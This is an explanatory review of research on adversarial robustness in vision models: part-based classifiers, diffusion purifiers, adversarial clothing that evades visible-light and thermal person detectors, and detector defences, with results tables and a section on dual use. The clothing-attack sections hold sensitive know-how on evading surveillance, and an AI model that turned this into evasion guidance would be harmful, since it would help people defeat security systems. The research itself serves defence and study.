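People are rarely fooled by adversarial examples, and according to one psychological theory they recognise an object by first dividing it into parts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a model called ROCK on this principle in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*. They cite the guided denoiser as one of many earlier defences and write that attackers can still evade most of them.

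ROCK works in two stages. A network first labels each region of the image with a part, such as a bird's head or a cat's leg. A scoring procedure then checks which parts touch each other against simple rules written by people, for example that a bird's head joins its torso. The score for a category *c* is

*S*(*c*) = Σ *N*(*r*) *m*(*r*) *P*(*r*) / Σ *N*(*r*),

where the sums run over the category's rules *r*. The term *m*(*r*) is 1 if the image satisfies the rule and 0 if not, *P*(*r*) is the network's confidence in the two parts, added up over their area, and *N*(*r*) is the number of times the link occurs in the training images. The category with the highest score wins.

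The yes-or-no term *m*(*r*) has no useful gradient, so a standard attack cannot work through it. Many defences have looked strong only because of such an obstacle, then failed once someone found a way around it. Li and colleagues therefore designed five adaptive attacks. Four try to make the first stage label the parts wrongly, for instance as background or as the parts of a different animal. The fifth skips the yes-or-no step and attacks the rest of the score. They also ran AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, with gradients from the best of their five.

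The results below are for a set of 125 categories, mostly animals. ResNet-50 is an ordinary convolutional network.

| Test | ResNet-50 | ROCK |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| White-box attack, *ε* = 0.5 | 20.2% | 31.3% |
| White-box attack, *ε* = 1 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| AutoAttack, *ε* = 1 | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| AutoAttack, *ε* = 8, both models adversarially trained | 11.5% | 17.3% |

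ROCK was more robust in every row, but its accuracy was still low. Without adversarial training, its accuracy fell sharply under changes far smaller than those in the competition. At *ε* = 0.5, a version that located whole objects scored 24.9%. Adding parts raised this to 27.9%, and adding the rules raised it to about 31%.

Li and colleagues also tried attacks that only query the model and need no gradients. Under one of these, on a smaller set of ten categories, ROCK kept 52.3% accuracy at *ε* = 8, while ResNet-50 fell to 10.7%. This is reassuring about black-box attackers, but query attacks are much weaker than white-box ones, so the results don't rule out a better adaptive attack than the team's five. In a 2026 paper, Hu's own group warned that ROCK's robustness may have been overestimated because of the step without gradients.

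### PartImageNet++

That warning appears in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2024 conference paper. ROCK needs images with labelled parts, and existing collections covered too few categories to test it on all of ImageNet. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the new dataset, which has 100,000 images, 100 for each ImageNet category, with more than 400,000 outlined parts.

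Li and colleagues trained a network on these outlines and used it to label the parts in the rest of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. They then trained a ResNet-50 to name the object while small additional layers predicted its parts from the same internal features. The additional layers push the network towards features that carry information about parts. The researchers removed these layers after training, leaving an ordinary classifier with no hand-written rules and no step that blocks gradients, so a standard white-box attack already targets the complete defence.

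Both models in the next table had the same adversarial training, with *ε* = 4. Li and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack on 10,000 images. Two of the attacks limit the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel, and neither model was trained against them.

| Test | Without parts | With parts |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| *ε* = 4 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| *ε* = 8 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
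| Limit on the sum of all changes (*l*₁) | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Limit on the overall distance (*l*₂) | 21.6% | 24.3% |

Parts help in every test, but only by one to three percentage points. They raised the average over the four attacks from 19.3% to 20.8%. The best earlier ResNet-50 in the comparison had reached 17.1%, so more of the improvement on earlier work came from a better training recipe than from parts. The automatic labels were also essential, because a model trained with only hand-drawn labels did worse than one with no parts.

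On the 125 categories used for ROCK, the new model scored 42.3% at *ε* = 4 and ROCK scored 34.2%. At *ε* = 8, they scored 18.9% and 17.3%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better.

### Purifying images with a diffusion model

With ADBM, Hu's group returned to the idea of cleaning an image before classifying it. ADBM builds on DiffPure, another group's defence that uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in stages. DiffPure adds enough random noise to an image to drown out the adversarial noise, then uses the diffusion model to remove both.

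In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) identify a basic conflict in this method. Adding more random noise removes more of the attacker's noise, but also more of the picture. The diffusion model has also been trained only on clean pictures with random noise added, so it hasn't learned to remove any of the attacker's noise that remains.

They began by attacking DiffPure more thoroughly than its creators had. DiffPure adds random noise that differs from run to run, which makes a single gradient unreliable. They therefore averaged the gradients from 20 runs at each of 200 attack steps, calculating them through the entire cleaning process. On CIFAR-10, with *ε* = 8, this lowered DiffPure's accuracy from the published 71.3% to 45.8%. Doubling the number of runs or steps made no further difference.

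ADBM retrains the diffusion model for purification. During training, the input at stage *t* contains the clean picture, random noise and a share of adversarial noise. That share is greatest at the noisiest stage and shrinks to zero at the last one, so the model learns to turn an attacked picture back into a clean one. The adversarial noise comes from an attack on the classifier through the purifier, with the classifier's weights fixed. When Li and colleagues generated the adversarial noise without the classifier, ADBM's average accuracy under attack fell from 53.5% to 50.1%, little better than DiffPure's 49.1%.

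The next table shows white-box results on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues tested both purifiers with their strong adaptive attack. They used AutoAttack to test the adversarially trained model, which had been trained only against attacks of the first kind.

| Defence | Original images | *ε* = 8 | *l*₁ limit | *l*₂ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (best at *ε* = 8) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
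| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Adversarial training does far better against the attack it prepares for, but far worse against the other two. ADBM holds up reasonably well against all three and requires no change to the classifier. Its lead over DiffPure is modest, and the results varied by about two points between runs. Both purifiers used a fast five-stage cleaning process here. With its original 100 stages, DiffPure had kept 45.8% at *ε* = 8, close to ADBM's figure.

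Li and colleagues also prove that if ADBM's training loss reached zero, a single cleaning step would remove all the adversarial noise. In practice the loss does not reach zero, and an attacker can look for noise that the purifier handles badly. The white-box results show that such noise exists for about half of the images.

Black-box attacks barely affected ADBM. On pictures of house numbers, its accuracy stayed between 92.9% and 93.5% under four such attacks, while the best adversarially trained model ranged from 67.2% to 88.6%. One of the four used noise made with the unprotected classifier, the kind of test that the guided denoiser had also passed. The adaptive results better indicate how ADBM would fare against a determined attacker, although they come from the team that built it.

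## Testing person detectors in the real world

The 2017 competition dealt only with image files. Hu's group has since also made physical adversarial examples, mostly clothing that makes person detectors miss the wearer, and has trained detectors to resist these examples.

### Why real objects are harder

An object detector finds objects, such as people, in an image and draws a box around each. It gives every box a confidence score and discards boxes that score below a set threshold. To hide a person, an attacker has to lower the score of every box around that person to below the threshold.

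A physical attacker has to settle on one object before the camera takes any pictures of it, whereas someone attacking an image file can choose each pixel for that one picture. Clothing, for example, has to work when the wearer turns and different parts of it come into view, when the cloth folds and stretches, when lighting changes the colours, and when it covers fewer pixels at a distance.

Viewing angle was the main problem for earlier attacks. Other groups had used a printed patch to hide people from detectors, but it stopped working when the person turned and the camera saw only part of it. Zhanhao Hu, Huang and colleagues, with Xiaolin Hu as last author, measured this effect on edited photographs in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). They used average precision (AP), which combines how many of the people a detector finds with how many of its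 boxes are correct. One earlier patch lowered the AP of YOLOv2, a widely used detector, from 100% to 35.2% when it was fully visible. When only random pieces of a repeated version of the patch were visible, the AP was 82.7%.

Hu aims to expose weaknesses in detectors, and the papers mention autonomous driving and video surveillance as uses that depend on reliable ones. The thermal studies use street scenes from a dataset made for driver assistance. But in most of the experiments, a person stands a few metres from a fixed camera, which is closer to surveillance than to driving, so the results don't show how a moving car would respond.

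### The clothing studies

In the 2022 visible-light study, three people wore each garment and turned slowly in front of a camera two metres away, indoors and outdoors. This gave 192 test images per garment. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the YOLOv2 detector missed the person in 89% of images for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for clothing with random colours.

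The new result was that the clothing worked from many angles, though less well at a distance and from the side, where the camera sees less of it. Versions made for three other detectors had success rates of 70% to 93%, but the lowest, for YOLOv3, came from images that the researchers had first reduced to half size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that clothing made for one detector does not work very well against others.

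Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so printed colours do not affect them in the same way. The group's first thermal attack worked from only one direction. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), Zhu, Hu and colleagues extended it to many angles. They filmed five volunteers turning at distances of three, five and seven metres, and took 900 images for each type of clothing. The adversarial clothing lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 64.6%, a random design by 28.3% and ordinary clothing by 4.0%. Clothing that only blocked body heat lowered the AP by 22.8%, so hiding heat does not explain most of the effect.

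When the wearer faced the camera, the success rate stayed above 80% up to seven metres and then fell quickly. Results on detectors not used in the design varied widely. Even a version designed against several detectors lowered the AP of Deformable DETR, which has a different type of architecture, by only 16.2%.

Earlier adversarial clothing was conspicuous to people even when detectors missed it. The next visible-light study, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023), produced designs that looked more like normal clothes. In 2024 the group presented work at NeurIPS on evading detectors at longer distances.

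In the thermal paper published in TPAMI in 2025, Zhu and colleagues used 3D models of a person and clothing to make their simulations more realistic. They tested the result on eight volunteers, who turned in front of a thermal camera at the same three distances as before. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos, half of them recorded indoors, and marked the people in them by hand. The detector was YOLOv9, a much newer model than those in the 2022 studies.

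| Clothing | Success rate indoors | Success rate outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Randomly placed patches | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Adversarial | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The control in the second row shows that most of the effect comes from the design and not just from wearing something unusual. At five metres, the success rate was above 77% from every angle tested. It stayed above 74% in sun, cloud and fog, but fell to about 61% when standing volunteers crossed their arms. The clothing also worked less well in hot weather and beyond eight metres.

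Success still depended partly on knowing which detector was in use. Clothing designed for YOLOv9 had a success rate of 50% against YOLOv8 but only 19% against DINO, another detector. Designing for three detectors at once raised these rates to 68% and 57%.

Zhu and colleagues tried several defences in simulation. The best, adversarial training, reduced the attack's success rate from 86.38% to 75.10%. They made only one training image in ten adversarial because a larger share had lowered average precision on ordinary images by more than 10% in a related defence that used random patches.

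### One set of clothes against nine defences

Most published defences for object detectors are designed for adversarial patches, which cover much less of a person than clothing does. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (October 2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues examined whether these defences also work against adversarial clothing.

They began with FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong responses inside the network. Against patches of the usual size, the detector Faster R-CNN had an AP above 53% with FNC and 37% without it. FNC no longer helped when the patch was one and a half times as wide and designed with knowledge of the defence.

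The team then tested nine defences on one set of real clothes. Two people wore the set and turned in front of a camera. Faster R-CNN missed them in 96% of images without a defence, and in 65% to 98% with one. The researchers had used only two of the nine defences when designing the clothes, but the other seven failed as well. Two of those seven, SAC and NAPGuard, try to locate patches in the image, and with either one the miss rate stayed at 96%.

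A defence that works against small patches also needs testing against attacks that cover most of the body. It needs testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence, as the guided denoiser had already shown for image files. An adversarially trained detector missed the wearer in only 5% of images when the clothes were designed for an undefended detector, but in 77% when they were designed for the trained detector.

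Simulation can also rank defences incorrectly. Of the nine defences tested, Jedi did best against the simulated clothes but came fifth against the real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Jedi had benefited from unrealistic features of the 3D images. The real-world test used only two wearers and one detector, so small differences between defences mean little, but the defences clearly failed overall.

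### Training the backbone

The adversarially trained detector, which did best against the shared set of clothes, came from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023). A detector's backbone extracts features from the image, and other modules use them to locate and name objects. Developers usually pretrain the backbone to classify ImageNet photographs, then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with labelled boxes.

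Adversarial training looks for weights *θ* that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change to each image:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with no pixel changed by more than *ε*

Here *f* is the detector with weights *θ*, *y* contains the correct boxes and labels, and E is the average over training images. The loss *L* sums the errors in naming objects and placing boxes. Earlier researchers had used this method only in the second stage, starting from a backbone pretrained on ordinary images.

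Li and colleagues first retested those earlier detectors with 20-step white-box attacks. They kept the same limit on pixel changes, *ε*, and only made the steps smaller, each a quarter of *ε*. One defence, AARD, had a published AP of 41.5% under attack, but in this test its AP fell to 0.7%, below that of a detector with no defence.

Their own method has two stages:

1. Start with a backbone that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet.
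2. Train the whole detector adversarially, changing the backbone's weights at a tenth of the normal learning rate.

The low learning rate helps the backbone keep the robustness it has already learned. In one experiment, raising the rate to its normal value reduced AP under attack from 32.2% to 21.2%.

To save time, the second stage uses FreeAT, which calculates both how to improve the weights and how to alter the image to increase the detector's error in a single backward pass through the network. This is possible because the two calculations share most of their steps. FreeAT repeats each batch of images four times, carrying the adversarial change over from one pass to the next. It takes about as long as ordinary training, while running a standard ten-step attack at every update took 20 times as long and gave almost the same robustness.

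The next table shows results on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 types of object. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of their combined area. The attack uses *ε* = 4 and is designed to make the detector mislabel objects.

| Detector | Training | AP, original images | AP, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.1% |
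| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2% | 18.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 60.9% | 1.4% |
| FCOS | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 35.6% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | Adversarial, robust backbone | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 61.9% | 0.2% |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 44.8% | 18.4% |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.1% | 27.7% |

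The robust backbone improved both measures over earlier adversarial training, but all three detectors still scored 12 to 15 points lower on original images than with ordinary training. The detectors work quite differently, yet they score similarly under attack when they share a backbone. A more modern backbone of about the same size raised Faster R-CNN to 55.4% on original images and 32.4% under attack. Li and colleagues concluded that the backbone matters more for robustness than the modules that follow it.

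They suggest that a robust backbone suppresses adversarial noise early, before it builds up from layer to layer as it did in the guided denoiser experiments.

Longer training did not make up for a backbone without robust pretraining. Robust pretraining takes roughly three to four times as much computation as ordinary pretraining, but developers can download backbones that others have already trained. The study's attacks made small changes throughout an image file, so they did not test resistance to clothing designed to fool detectors.

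### PBCAT

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapted this training to physical attacks. Clothing makes large changes to part of an image, whereas standard adversarial training prepares a detector for tiny changes everywhere. Training on patches alone does not solve the problem either, because a detector can learn to resist patches and still fail on clothing. PBCAT therefore combines both kinds of change:

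*δ* = *M* × *δ*ₚ + *δ*ₐ

The patch change *δ*ₚ can alter a pixel value by up to 64 on a 0–255 scale, and the change to the whole image, *δ*ₐ, can alter it by up to 4. The mask *M* is 1 where the patch applies and 0 elsewhere.

To make the mask, the program gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch. It places the patch at a random point near the middle of the object's box, since a fixed position would reveal where the box should be. The side of the patch is about 28% of the box's diagonal. The program divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and calculates how strongly the loss depends on the pixels in each. It keeps the half with the strongest effect, so training concentrates on where the detector is most vulnerable.

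PBCAT also starts from a robust backbone and uses FreeAT, repeating each batch eight times. One backward pass provides the gradients for the weights, the patches and the whole-image change, however many objects there are. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for the earlier recipe.

Li and colleagues tested the detector on a printed-patch attack from another group and on simulations of their own group's 2022 and 2023 visible-light adversarial clothing. All the attacks were white-box and designed against the defended detector. The patch tests used photographs of pedestrians, and the clothing tests used a 3D figure placed in photographed scenes. The table shows average precision (AP) for Faster R-CNN.

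| Defence | Photographs, no attack | Patch | 3D scenes, no attack | 2022 clothing | 2023 clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Robust backbone recipe | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Jedi was the best defence against the patch among those without adversarial training, but it was almost useless against clothing. The robust backbone recipe did much better on clothing, although it was not trained on patches or clothes. PBCAT improved on the recipe by 29.7 points on the 2022 clothing and 16.8 points on the 2023 clothing.

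Against the 2023 clothing, training on patches alone gave an AP of 0.8%. Adding the whole-image change raised it to 19.5%, and choosing the most vulnerable squares raised it to 56.4%. Larger training patches did not help against the 2022 clothing, perhaps because they destroy too much information about the object.

The gains varied more on other detectors. With PBCAT, FCOS had an AP of 55.1% against the 2022 clothing but 26.0% against the 2023 clothing, while DN-DETR had 16.8% and 56.8%, respectively.

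The loss of ordinary accuracy appears small here, at 0.8 points on the pedestrian photographs, and AP rose in the 3D scenes. But these tests are easy, so they can understate the loss. The robust backbone recipe lost only 0.3 points on the same photographs, despite losing about 13 on COCO's 80 object types. Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy and leave open whether it is unavoidable.

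The PBCAT paper argues that simulated attacks are enough to test a defence, because printing errors and changes in lighting usually make real attacks weaker. Jedi's poor result on real clothes is a reason for caution about this argument. The paper also reports that PBCAT detected the wearers in most frames of four videos of people in adversarial clothing, but it gives no success rate. PBCAT was not one of the nine defences in the October 2025 test, so its performance against the clothes used in that test is unknown.

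### The dual-use question

Publishing an attack can help people who want to evade detectors as well as those who want to improve them. This objection to publishing is stronger when a paper includes enough detail to reproduce the attack, or when researchers release their code, as Zhang and colleagues did. An evader can use a published method immediately, but a defence protects nobody until a system's operators adopt it.

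Both 2022 clothing papers briefly address misuse. Hu and colleagues warn of "potentially unwanted applications", including problems for camera security, but reply that earlier attacks led researchers to develop defences, which made systems more secure. In the thermal study, Zhu and colleagues write that adversarial techniques "should be used carefully" and could threaten AI systems if abused, but also encourage work on defences. Neither statement mentions publishing the results while withholding the details needed to make the clothes.

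The October 2025 paper reports an attack that defeats nine defences but does not discuss misuse. The conclusion and limitations of the 2025 thermal paper do not mention misuse either.

PBCAT gives some support to the group's justification, since the group used its own clothing attacks to find out which defences worked and to measure a better one. This shows that the attacks benefit research, but not that the benefit outweighs the help they give people trying to evade detection. The attacks' limits reduce that help somewhat, particularly their weaker performance at a distance and against unfamiliar detectors.

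Li and colleagues point out that more robust detectors could threaten privacy by making surveillance more effective. They judge that the security benefits generally outweigh this risk and call for responsible use, but do not propose specific safeguards.
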